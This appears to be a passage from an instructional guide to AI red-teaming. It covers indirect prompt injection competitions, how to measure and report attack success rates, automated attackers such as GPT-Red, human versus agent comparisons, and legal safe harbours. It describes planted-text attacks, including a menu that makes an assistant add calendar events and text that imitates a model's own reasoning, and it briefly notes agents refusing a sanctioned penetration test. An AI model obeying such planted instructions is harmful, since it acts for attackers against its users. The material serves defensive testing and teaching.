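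A weak model is a sensible place to begin because attacks on it often succeed, and a learner can compare the successes with near misses to see what made the difference. But success against a weak model is poor evidence of skill against current products. Once an attack works reliably, the learner should try it on the most resistant model available and find out why it fails.

Practising only on the strongest model has drawbacks too. People learn little from hundreds of identical refusals, and a rare success may depend on a quirk of that model. Testing each promising attack on models from two or three developers helps show whether it works more generally. In client work, though, testers have to attack the client's own product, with its actual model, tools and filters.

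Learners can practise between competitions using public material. Microsoft's researchers released the LLMail-Inject code and data. Gray Swan released the Arena's test environment without most of the successful attacks, so people can write their own and run them against any model. It also published 95 attacks that worked against Qwen but not against any closed model. The AgentBeats scenarios and scoring code are also public.

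### Newer models and later rounds

Developers have since replaced the models in these competitions, and some of the newer ones are much harder to attack. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) relays results on a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. A single attempt against Claude Opus 5 had a 0.2% chance of success. With 15 attempts, the figures were:

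- 2.0% for Claude Opus 5
- 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5
- 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8
- 5.9% for Claude Sonnet 5
- 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic published this comparison of its own models with a competitor's. The benchmark also uses a fixed set of attacks, so a person who adapted their attacks to Claude Opus 5 might do better.

Dziemian and colleagues planned to update the Arena every quarter with new competitions. In December 2026 Gray Swan (2026) launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 benchmarks that includes one for indirect prompt injection. By then the company's platform had more than 23,000 red-teamers. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues that such competitions remain valuable because models are increasingly robust to known, static attacks.

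In 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his AI assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it leak a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded (Willison, 2026). At the Arena's success rate for the older Claude Opus 4.5, that many attempts would have produced about 30 successes, although Arena entrants could see much more of what the agent was doing.

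But the 2,000 people averaged only three attempts each. Successful teams in LLMail-Inject typically needed dozens or hundreds of attempts, against much weaker models. Most of Irarrázaval's challengers stopped long before they could have learned how the assistant responded to different approaches.

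## How to measure and report a red-team result

A professional tester estimates how likely the next attack is to work, and explains how the test produced that estimate and how uncertain it is. A developer can't work out that likelihood from knowing that nobody got the secret out of Irarrázaval's email assistant in 6,000 attempts, or that a tester with one lucky prompt can break a different product in a minute.

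### Five rates from one test

The attack success rate is successes divided by attempts, and the tester's choices affect both numbers.

**Example – A tester makes 400 attempts on an email assistant**

A tester makes 20 attempts in each of 20 scenarios, and an automatic judge counts 40 successes. A human reviewer rejects eight of them. The reviewer also finds that 16 of the failures were crashes that happened before the assistant read the attack, and that all 400 attempts are rewordings of 25 techniques.

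| Calculation | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's successes ÷ all attempts (40/400) | 10% | How often did the judge report a success? |
| Confirmed successes ÷ all attempts (32/400) | 8% | How often did an attempt really work? |
| Confirmed successes ÷ attempts the assistant read (32/384) | 8.3% | How often did the assistant follow an attack it had read? |
| Scenarios with a confirmed success ÷ all scenarios (10/20) | 50% | In how many situations did 20 tries produce a success? |
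| Techniques that worked at least once ÷ all techniques (3/25) | 12% | How many different kinds of attack worked? |

Each calculation is correct, but a client who sees only "8%" will get a very different impression of the product from one who sees only "50%". A report should therefore give the counts as well as the percentage, and state what the tester counted.

### One try or the best of many

Published success rates often measure the share of goals that an attacker reached after many tries, although the name suggests the share of attacks that succeeded. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study of two jailbreak methods against Llama 2, an open model from Meta. For the method that scored 31%, the original researchers judged one response to each harmful request. For the method that scored 89%, they collected 392 responses to each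 request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one.

If an attack works with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The gap between the two methods may therefore come mostly from the number of responses.

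Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to a version of Llama 2. They collected 50 responses to each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests produced at least one success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study scored 88% on the same model with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but anyone who claims to have a new attack should check that it does better than repeating the request without it.

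Reporting only the success rate within ten tries can hide an improvement in an attack. *PISmith* (2026), which presents a program that learns to write prompt injections, reports 87% success on the first try against one hardened model and 100% within ten. More varied training raised the first-try rate to 99%, while the ten-try rate stayed at 100%.

The same formula shows why a low success rate may offer little protection. The Arena's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is 0.5% per attempt, which gives an attacker a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.995^100) and a 92% chance in 500.

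Those chances assume that every attempt is equally likely to work. If one attack in 20 works 10% of the time and the other 19 never work, the average is still 0.5%, but an attacker who picks one attack at random and repeats it 100 times has only about a 5% chance of success. Chouldechova and colleagues found a related effect when they raised the temperature. The average success rate for a single response stayed near 20% at most settings, but the rate for the best of 49 responses rose because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Testers should therefore report results for each attack and scenario as well as the average.

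### What a run of failures can rule out

If an attack never works in 100 attempts, its true success rate may still be as high as about 3%. An attack with a true rate of 3% would fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time, so the test can't exclude that rate at the usual 95% confidence level. For *n* independent attempts without a success, the upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

A tester would need about 600 failures in a row to bring the limit down to 0.5%.

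By this formula, the 6,000 failed attempts against Irarrázaval's assistant would put the limit at 0.05%. But that limit would apply only to more attempts of the same casual kind, and a persistent attacker might succeed much more often.

Attempts by the same person are not independent either. A tester tends to return to the same ideas, writes in the same style and learns from each failure. If the first version of an idea fails because the model resists the whole approach, the next 30 versions will probably fail too, and all 31 failures together contain little more information than the first alone.

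**Example – Ten testers make 50 attempts each**

The testers succeed 25 times in 500 attempts, a rate of 5%. A simple 95% confidence interval, which treats all the attempts as independent, runs from 3.1% to 6.9%. Statisticians allow for grouped attempts by reducing the sample size:

*effective sample size* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of attempts per person and *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts by the same person. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes 500 attempts equivalent to about 85 independent ones and widens the interval to 0.4–9.6%.

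A tester can estimate the correlation only if the log records who made each attempt. Reporting each person's results separately is a good start. Results from a single tester can't be used to estimate how much better or worse someone else would have done.

### Reproducing a result that varies

When a model's outputs vary, a tester can replay an attack many times and report how often it works. Another tester can then check that frequency. SC Media claims that varying outputs make "reproducible exploit development impossible using standard methodology", which is right if the standard method is to replay an attack once and expect the same result.

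**Example – A lunch menu changes a calendar**

An AI office assistant reads the canteen menu and can add events to a shared calendar. With the owner's permission, a tester creates a test menu containing an instruction to add an event called Purple Sock Day. The tester then asks about lunch in 50 fresh conversations, and the assistant adds the event in 14 of them.

The success rate is 28%, with a 95% interval of about 17% to 42%. The simple interval is reasonable because the tester repeated one fixed attack and started a new conversation each time. A colleague who gets 11 successes in 50 has reproduced the finding. A colleague who gets none should look for a difference in the set-up, such as a new model version, a different temperature or an added filter. Even at a true rate of 17%, 50 failures in a row would happen less than once in a thousand tests.

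SC Media recommends recording how a model behaves at launch and repeating adversarial tests later to find out whether its safeguards have weakened. That comparison would be meaningless if testers could not reproduce results at all.

Testers should also separate finding an attack from measuring how often it works. Suppose a tester tries 40 prompts five times each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 20%. There is about a 91% chance that at least one will succeed three or more times. If the tester reports that prompt as working 60% of the time, the developer probably won't be able to reproduce that figure. The tester should choose the prompt first, then run it again and report only the new runs.

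### Judges and their errors

For an agent, the judge can often be a program that checks a log for a forbidden action, but judging text is harder. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of attack prompts, and many were unsure what to count. A model may start by refusing and then give the harmful information anyway, or it may answer a request for bomb-making instructions with fiction that would never work. One interviewee, who came from another country, struggled to judge prompts about smoking cannabis because the two countries' laws differed.

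Most interviewees trusted human judgement more than automatic judges, but only eight described any human evaluation in their work. Scale was one reason, as a competition organiser had more than two million interactions to assess, too many for people to read. Another interviewee combined a keyword search with two other evaluators, because keywords alone produced many errors and a model judge could give different scores to the same prompt. A third interviewee recommended testing a judge on the task before relying on it.

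Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry. The researchers also excluded projects on security exploits, so the interviews are better evidence about academic jailbreak research than about how companies test agents.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a judge's errors. If *α* is the true success rate, *t* is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *f* is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the expected measured rate is

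*tα* + *f*(1 − *α*)

If a judge recognises 90% of successes and wrongly accepts 2% of failures, a true success rate of 0.5% will be measured as about 2.4%, and roughly four in five of the reported successes will be false. When successes are rare, a person should therefore check every one that the judge reports. Missed successes are harder to find. Even if a reviewer reads 100 supposed failures and finds no successes among them, up to 3% of all supposed failures could still be successes, which is several times the rate the tester is trying to measure.

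Judges can also distort comparisons between products. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed 50% of the time on each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of error on each system. Testers should check the judge separately on each model and each type of attack.

Even with a good judge, a high success rate is poor evidence that a model is unsafe if the test requests are ones it could reasonably answer. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 "harmful" requests and found some that any chatbot could reasonably answer, such as a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly asked for something that OpenAI's policy prohibited.

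### Many successes from a few techniques

Duplicates are common in published collections of attacks. A practitioner interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that a dataset with more than 100 harmful actions mostly repeated the same actions in different words.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a large collection of successful attacks helps a developer build a better defence. The researchers used two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to attack small open models on 560 practice tasks. They then trained the models to resist the attacks each tool had found, and tested them with three attacks not used in the training. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, on which the most successful of the three attacks worked.

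| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation of good answers | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of good answers | 6 | 5 |

PISmith found more successful attacks than RL-Hammer on both models, but training on PISmith's attacks gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. The difference in attack success was large only on Qwen3-4B, where PISmith broke 69% of the practice tasks and RL-Hammer broke 33%.

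He and colleagues suggest that the tools kept reusing a few techniques. Both tools encouraged variety by measuring differences in wording, which a tool can produce just by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The researchers instead used a language model to describe how each attack worked, leaving out names and addresses. A program then reduced the descriptions to a small set of recurring techniques, and a second model graded how well those techniques explained a new set of attacks. The grades for both older tools stopped improving early, so their later successes added little that was new.

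The evidence for the main result is thin. Three of the four gaps are only one or two tasks. If the two Qwen3-4B agents were equally vulnerable, a gap of eight or more tasks would still appear about one time in ten, according to a simple test that ignores the fact that both agents faced the same tasks. The researchers also picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, as Help Net Security points out, so the percentages don't describe everyday use. Nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement.

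The researchers' tool, which is rewarded for finding new techniques, gave the best defence in all four settings. It also collected the most attacks, so a large number of successes isn't harmful in itself. A sensible report groups rewordings of the same technique and gives both the number of techniques and the number of successes.

The study also shows why a red-team result should include the attacker's strength. On the same 40 tasks, with about 250 tries per task, one automated search for attacks broke an undefended GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on 50% of tasks, and another broke it on 92.5%.

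Reports on defences should also include how often the agent completes the user's task. A detector called PromptGuard cut one attack's success rate against Qwen3-4B from 46% to 0.2%. But the detector discards any document it flags, and the agent finished the user's task only 16% of the time, compared with 32% without the detector.

### The instructions given to testers

The wording of a tester's instructions can also change the result. Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods (38 manual and 190 automated) in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026). Instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some didn't define what would count as harmful, while others defined each category in detail.

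The researchers then took instructions from five real exercises for human testers and adapted each one to three kinds of harm, described at three levels of detail. This gave 45 sets of instructions. An attacking model wrote 100 attacks for each set and sent them to five target models, for a total of 22,500 simulated attacks. An automatic judge assessed the 20,812 usable responses that remained after technical failures.

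| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

These averages combine results that differed by kind of harm. Very specific instructions helped only with psychological harm, and for physical harm and threats to personal autonomy, the success rate fell as the instructions became more specific. Long instructions had the highest raw success rate, but short ones did better once the researchers controlled for the target model, the kind of harm and the original template.

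The results for level of detail are the most reliable because the researchers varied it deliberately. The examples and definitions came with the five original templates, which also differed in other ways. Collecting thousands of responses doesn't make up for having only five templates, just as running thousands of attempts doesn't make up for having only a few testers. Feffer and colleagues included the template as a separate source of variation in their statistical model, but they acknowledge that other differences between templates may explain part of these effects. They found the same patterns with a more capable model as the attacker, but nobody has yet repeated the experiment with people.

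For open-ended exercises, it is good practice to report the attack success rate together with the instructions the red team received. If the team found few privacy problems, the reader needs to know whether the instructions asked anyone to look for them. Feffer and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret any attack success rate without the instructions, which is too strong for a single fixed attack with a clear success rule. When the full instructions are too sensitive to share, the report can at least describe their length, the harms they named, and any examples or definitions.

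### Tools for repeated tests

Four free tools cover most of this work:

- **PyRIT**, Microsoft's Python framework, suits a campaign of varied attacks, including conversations over several turns.
- **garak** is a vulnerability scanner for language models. It sends a library of known attacks and runs automatic detectors on the replies, which makes it useful for a quick first check.
- **Inspect**, from the UK AI Security Institute, is a general framework for evaluations. The tester supplies the cases, the model or agent and a scoring method, and Inspect runs the test and keeps detailed logs.
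- **AgentDojo** is a simulated workplace for testing indirect prompt injection. Its agents handle office work, Slack messages, travel and banking. Each test pairs a user's request with an attacker's goal, and the software checks whether the agent carried out either.

A study by He and colleagues shows how testers can use AgentDojo. It ran 97 ordinary tasks without an attack to measure the agent's usefulness, then 420 pairs of tasks for each fixed attack. A clean result from garak or AgentDojo's built-in attacks covers only static attacks. Testers still have to choose the success rule and check the judge, whichever tool they use.

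### A model finding report

The following report completes the invented canteen example. It leaves out the attack text, which belongs in a separate file with restricted access because many people may read the report.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Text in the canteen menu can make the office assistant add a calendar event |
| Summary | The attack worked in 14 of 50 conversations. Severity is low. We recommend asking employees to approve new events. |
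| System | Test copy of the assistant, build 12. The attached settings file lists the model version, system prompt, temperature and tools. |
| Scope | Test menu, test accounts and test calendar, 2–4 March, with the owner's written permission |
| Attacker and route | Anyone who can edit the menu, such as a catering supplier. The attacker does not need access to the assistant. |
| People affected | Employees who ask about lunch, and everyone who uses the shared calendar |
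| Success rule | An event with the agreed test name appears in the calendar, and the employee did not ask for it |
| Judge | A program that searches the calendar log. The tester checked all 50 results by hand and found no errors. |
| Method | One fixed attack and one fixed request, repeated in 50 fresh conversations. The tester had already made 120 exploratory attempts, which the result excludes. |
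| Result | 14 of 50, or 28% (95% interval 17–42%) |
| Comparison | With an ordinary menu, the assistant added no unrequested events in 50 conversations |
| Other wordings | Two rewordings worked in 9 of 50 and 17 of 50 conversations. They use the same technique, so this is one finding. |
| Visibility | The assistant mentioned the new event to the employee in 5 of the 14 successes |
| Impact | Unwanted entries in a shared calendar. The assistant cannot delete events, invite outsiders or read private calendars. |
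| Cause | The assistant can change the calendar without approval while it is reading untrusted text |
| Recommended fix | Application code should hold each new event until the employee approves it |
| Retest | After the fix, the assistant proposed the event in 13 of 50 conversations, but none reached the calendar without approval. All 20 events that employees requested and approved appeared correctly. |
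| Limits | One tester, one model version, English only. The 28% applies to this attack and may not hold for others. |
| Evidence | Complete logs, settings and test program attached. Attack text available to named staff on request. |

The summary comes near the top because a manager may read no further. A developer needs the later fields to repeat the test. The retest also shows that the attack worked on the model about as often after the fix as before. If the report gave only the number of unwanted events, the developer might think the model had become resistant to the attack and later remove the approval step.

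## What automation leaves for people to do

Software can now write, test and improve a prompt injection without a person typing anything, so someone about to spend a year learning this work may reasonably ask how much of it will be left. The argument that automation will shrink the career has four premises: machines can generate attacks, they find the same vulnerabilities people do, they cost less than people do, and employers will therefore need fewer people. The evidence is strongest for the first premise and weakest for the last.

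### A model trained to attack

Automated red-teaming used to have an obvious weakness. Programs often repeated known attacks or produced new ones that did not work, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*. The company has since trained a model to do better. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how it learns by competing against defending models. Each round has five steps:

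1. The software picks a task for a defending agent and a place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email.
2. The attacking model receives a goal, such as leaking a simulated private file. It tries attacks on the defending agent, sees what happens and revises them.
3. Automatic checks reject a final attack that breaks the rules, for instance by changing text that an outsider could not reach.
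4. The attacking model earns a reward if the attack works. The defending model earns one for resisting it and finishing the task.
5. Training adjusts both models, so each tends to face a stronger opponent later.

In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow range of attacks. Adding more defenders, each resistant to different attacks, encouraged it to look for each one's particular weakness.

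GPT-Red's full training run took about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the same stage of training for a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It keeps GPT-Red inside the company, so outside testers cannot use it.

The first premise therefore holds for prompt injection. The case is weaker for jailbreaks, attacks through images and attacks spread over several turns, because GPT-Red has had less training on all three.

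### Comparisons between people and machines

It is harder to establish whether machines find what people find, because the published comparisons measure different things.

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts on Crucible, a free set of capture-the-flag challenges that their company, Dreadnode, runs. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users tried 30 challenges involving language models. They solved 69.5% of the challenges they attacked with any automation and 47.6% of those they attacked only by hand.

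This compares people who wrote programs with people who typed their attempts by hand, so a person was behind every success. The two groups probably also differed in skill and persistence. Users automated their attempts in only 347 of roughly 6,600 user-challenge pairs. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with eight for manual sessions. Someone who lost interest after three messages counted as a manual failure.

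Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise an attack and then use a program to try variations. The advice is sensible, but their figures don't directly support it. Users who combined manual and automated sessions solved 63.1% of their challenges, while those who used only automation solved 76.9%. People may have turned to automation after failing by hand, which would have left the combined group with harder problems.

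In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) came closer to a direct comparison of people and automation. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences. They also held a contest with over 500 entrants and ran an automated search in which a language model revised earlier attacks. The contest and the search shared 29 scenarios, each pairing a defence with a model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.

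| Attacker | Scenarios broken, out of 29 |
|---|---|
| All entrants together | 100% |
| Best entrant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search | 69% |
| The other two entrants who tried all 29 | Below 69% |

The 100% combines the results of many people, sometimes hundreds on one scenario, while the search had a single run of up to 800 queries on each. The best individual beat the search by only about two scenarios. Entrants were at a disadvantage, though, because the organisers did not tell them that a defence might be in place, while the search received a detector's confidence that it had caught an attack.

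By July 2026, machines had a clear lead over people in at least one setting. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. The scenarios were in OpenAI's copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, and GPT-Red had not trained on them.

The 13% probably describes a typical human attack, since Wallace and colleagues call their measure an average attack success rate. The human entrants' combined success rate was probably higher, because in the original Arena people broke even the most resistant model in about a third of scenarios. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the 13% when it could write only one attack, and did better when it could test its attacks first.

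A general-purpose model can therefore do about as well as an ordinary contest entrant on a set task, and a specialised one can do much better. No one yet knows whether GPT-Red would beat several hundred people working on the same scenario, or a few excellent testers with plenty of time. Wallace and colleagues say their result does not mean GPT-Red is universally better than people, who may find scenarios or kinds of attack it would not consider.

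Conventional penetration testing allows a comparison under more realistic conditions. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave ten professionals and several AI agents access to a university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers scored each flaw for severity and technical difficulty, and compared about ten hours of each professional's work with the first ten hours of work by ARTEMIS, an agent the researchers had built.

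A person came first, and ARTEMIS came second when it ran on a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. With GPT-5 alone, it came seventh. Three of the six other agents found nothing, two of them because they refused the task.

People and agents also found different flaws. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious weakness through a graphical web page, while ARTEMIS, which works through text commands, missed it. But ARTEMIS broke into an older server that the professionals had abandoned because their browsers could not load it. When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found all four, so it had more trouble recognising these flaws than exploiting them.

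Ten people on one network are too few for firm conclusions. The defenders also knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked.

The models are also old. Mulla and colleagues' data ends in March 2025, and the strongest models in the other two studies were from the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro generation. Developers have since released several newer generations, so any human advantage seen in those studies may have narrowed or disappeared.

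### What each side costs

Lin and colleagues calculated the cost of ARTEMIS from what the model providers charged. They compared it with the average salary of a US penetration tester, $125,034 a year, or about $60 an hour.

| Tester | Place | Valid findings | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1st | 13 of 13 | $60, at the average salary |
| ARTEMIS, mixture of models | 2nd | 9 of 11 | $59 |
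| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 7th | 6 of 11 | $18 |

The second place and the $18 rate reported in the paper's abstract belong to different versions of the agent, which a reader could easily miss. The version that placed second cost as much as the average professional.

Hired experts cost more than a salary suggests, and even the more expensive version of ARTEMIS is cheap by comparison. The ARTEMIS study paid each professional $2,000 for about ten hours. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence against prompt injection, seven expert red-teamers from a specialist company worked a total of 144 hours for about $20,000. This works out to roughly $139 an hour, or $52 for each of the 386 attacks that succeeded against at least one model.

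The agents' hourly costs don't include human labour. A member of the research team watched every agent session, ready to stop it, while the university's IT staff monitored the network. Someone also had to check the findings, and five of the cheaper version's 11 findings were invalid. If a professional earning $60 an hour had watched that version throughout, the total cost would have been $78 an hour. The observers were students, and one person may eventually be able to supervise several agents, so the extra cost could be much lower.

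Machines are clearly cheaper than people for making another thousand attack attempts. Their cost advantage is smaller for a finished assessment, which also needs supervision and checking. An employer that wanted its own GPT-Red would also have to pay to train it, which few companies could afford.

### Whether employers will need fewer people

Cheaper attacks could reduce the number of jobs or lead employers to test more products more often. The studies above measured attacks, not hiring, so they cannot show which effect will be larger.

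Producing attacks in bulk is the work most exposed to automation. OpenAI says human exercises cannot supply the volume and variety of attacks it needs for training, and GPT-Red now produces them. Hourly contractors who write many versions of a known attack are therefore in a weaker position than staff who decide what to test. OpenAI says it will continue human and third-party red-teaming alongside GPT-Red, but does not say how many people that will involve.

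Better defences also make manual work less productive. When OpenAI's researchers reran the human attacks from the Arena dataset on GPT-5.6, none worked. GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts on that model in the same scenarios. At success rates this low, a contractor paid for each successful attack would struggle to earn a living.

Web security has been through a similar change. Mulla and colleagues point out that scanners such as Burp Scanner automated much of the search for SQL injection and cross-site scripting. Employers still pay penetration testers well. But those scanners followed fixed procedures, while an agent that can plan, exploit a flaw and write up its findings could replace more of the job.

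Training companies are more confident. OffSec's *Careers in offensive AI security* predicts specialised red-team roles, better-paid consulting and leadership positions for people who learn these skills now. The page also promotes OffSec's own certificate, so the company has a financial interest in the prediction. A count of job advertisements over several years, separating junior from senior posts, would be much better evidence.

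### OffSec's "Human Differential"

OffSec also argues that people will still do some of the work. *Introducing OSAI* calls this the "Human Differential", meaning "the acute adversarial judgment calls that humans need to make" to identify logic flaws and the limitations of language models. Hack The Box's *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE* (2026) uses a similar idea to sell a certificate. Both companies benefit if customers believe human skill will keep its value, but the claim could still be right. The evidence for it is better for some tasks that require judgement than for others.

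**Checking the judge**, the automatic grader that scores attacks, has the strongest support. An attacking program learns to do whatever its scoring rule rewards, including things that are not real attacks. Nasr and colleagues describe one that learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score but proved little about the defence. In an example from Wallace and colleagues, a model had instructions not to use emojis or symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grader counted the answer as a violation. Someone also inspected the one human attack that appeared to beat GPT-5.6 and found that it was a grading mistake.

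**Choosing the threat** was a human job in all of these studies. GPT-Red received a goal and a place to put its attack. In its best-known test, it attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It changed the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth over $100 and offered it for $0.50 too, and cancelled another customer's order. People had chosen the machine and set those three objectives. This shows that people still choose the threats at OpenAI, but it doesn't show that a model would choose badly, because GPT-Red wasn't tested on this. Feffer and colleagues found that human testers can turn a general description of the context into attacks, while automated testers need more detailed instructions.

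**Building the scenario** is already partly automatic. OpenAI converts tasks from its ordinary training into security tests by letting the attacker edit one email, file or web page. People still have to decide what a real attacker could reach. OpenAI, for example, does not let GPT-Red change a user's own instruction file. For the vending machine, GPT-Red also needed a description of the system and a simulation to practise in. A consultant with a new client often has neither, and has to find out how the product works before any automated attack can begin.

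The evidence for OffSec's claim about **judging impact** is mixed. ARTEMIS tended to report a finding immediately, whereas the best professionals were more likely to explore what further access it could give them. On one system, the agent submitted minor configuration faults and missed a flaw that gave control of the machine. Yet the stronger version of ARTEMIS had the second-highest severity score of all the participants, so it could find serious flaws. The study did not test whether it could explain to a client which flaw would cost the business most.

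**Finding a new type of attack** no longer requires a person. GPT-Red found that planted text could imitate a model's own reasoning, so the model treated the attacker's instruction as its own conclusion. Another research group independently found the same type of attack at about the same time. The attack succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and, after training, about 4% of the time against GPT-5.6.

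New types of attack are still valuable, whoever finds them. GPT-5.6 fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, but it had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. When the researchers kept whole scenarios and classes of successful attack out of its training, it resisted between just over half and 89% of them. A person who finds a type missing from the training data may therefore succeed much more often than 0.05% of the time. *PIPETTE* also found that automated tools can get stuck on a few techniques.

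### Skills that gain and lose value

Memorised jailbreaks and skill at rewording them by hand are losing value fastest, because a program can try hundreds of variations and developers can train models against the results. Running a standard scanner and passing on its output will be hard to sell for the same reason.

GPT-Red has had less training on images and long conversations, but OpenAI has said that it plans to extend the training to both. A newcomer therefore should not specialise in either one just because it looks safer from automation now.

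Programming is more useful than before, and most of the advertisements compared earlier already ask for it. A tester who directs an automated attacker also needs to define what it may change, notice when it is exploiting the scoring rule, and estimate how often its attacks really work. Knowledge of a client's business helps too, because somebody has to decide which harmful action is worth testing.

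Beginners may find these skills harder to learn. People often learn judgement by doing simple work under supervision, and simple work is the easiest to automate. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares the field with content moderation and warns that badly designed automation could limit opportunities to strengthen the human side of the work. It argues that tools should help testers develop expertise. An employer could do this by having juniors review an attacking program's reported successes and explain which ones are false.

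Learners can do the same exercise. After breaking an AgentDojo scenario by hand, they can write a program that tries 50 variations, then read every transcript and compare their own judgments with the program's scores.

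## Permission, containment and bug bounties

A learner who attacks AgentDojo's simulated office harms nobody, because its emails and bank accounts are invented. The same attack on a company's live assistant could expose a real customer's file, and the tester could lose their account, face a lawsuit or commit a crime. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI systems, tells learners to use its techniques only on their own systems, on practice platforms, in bug bounty programmes or where they have written permission.

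### What to agree before a test

**Example – A consultant tests an email assistant**

A company asks a consultant to find out whether a planted email can make its AI assistant leak invoices. Before the consultant sends anything, the two sides agree on six points in writing:

- The permission names the assistant and comes from a manager with authority over both the assistant and the mailboxes it reads.
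- The scope covers a test copy of the assistant from 4 to 8 May. It excludes employees' real mailboxes.
- The consultant controls two test accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim.
- The invoices are invented, and each has a unique number so that the consultant can trace a leak.
- The consultant must stop if the assistant reaches a real person's data or any system outside the scope.
- Urgent findings go to a named engineer by telephone and the rest go into a written report. The consultant may publish 90 days later.

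The stop rule needs more thought for an agent than for a website. A web tester usually chooses each request, but an agent chooses its next action based on what it has just read, so it can leave the agreed scope by itself. The consultant can reduce that risk with a test mail server that accepts messages to any address but delivers none, so a leaked invoice would appear in the server's log without reaching an outsider.

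### Terms of use, the law and safe harbours

A provider's terms of use are a contract. If a test breaches them, the provider can close the tester's account even if the test was legal. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who reveal flaws. A client's permission may not prevent a ban, because many products run on another company's model. The tester should ask whose terms apply and whether they allow adversarial testing.

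The main US law on unauthorised computer access is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In 2022, the Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek criminal charges under the act for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. This policy guides federal prosecutors, but it doesn't stop a company from suing and has no force in other countries. It also may not cover testing whether a chatbot produces racist text, because that isn't security research in the usual sense.

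A safe harbour is an organisation's promise not to take legal action against people who test its systems in good faith. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) called on AI companies to offer a legal safe harbour, which would protect researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect their accounts from closure. The most important condition was that a company could not decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves.

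In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a safe harbour for AI research that any of its customers can adopt. Organisations that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, exempt researchers from some restrictive terms of service, and support them if a third party makes a claim over authorised work. The announcement does not mention account closures, so the safe harbour may not protect researchers from losing their accounts.

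In *Safe Harbor*, its guide to the scheme, HackerOne says the organisation and the researcher should try to agree on whether the researcher acted in good faith. If they can't, they should look to common best practice. The organisation may not withdraw the protection afterwards. HackerOne says the scheme follows published recommendations, including *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others on how outsiders can disclose flaws in general-purpose AI.

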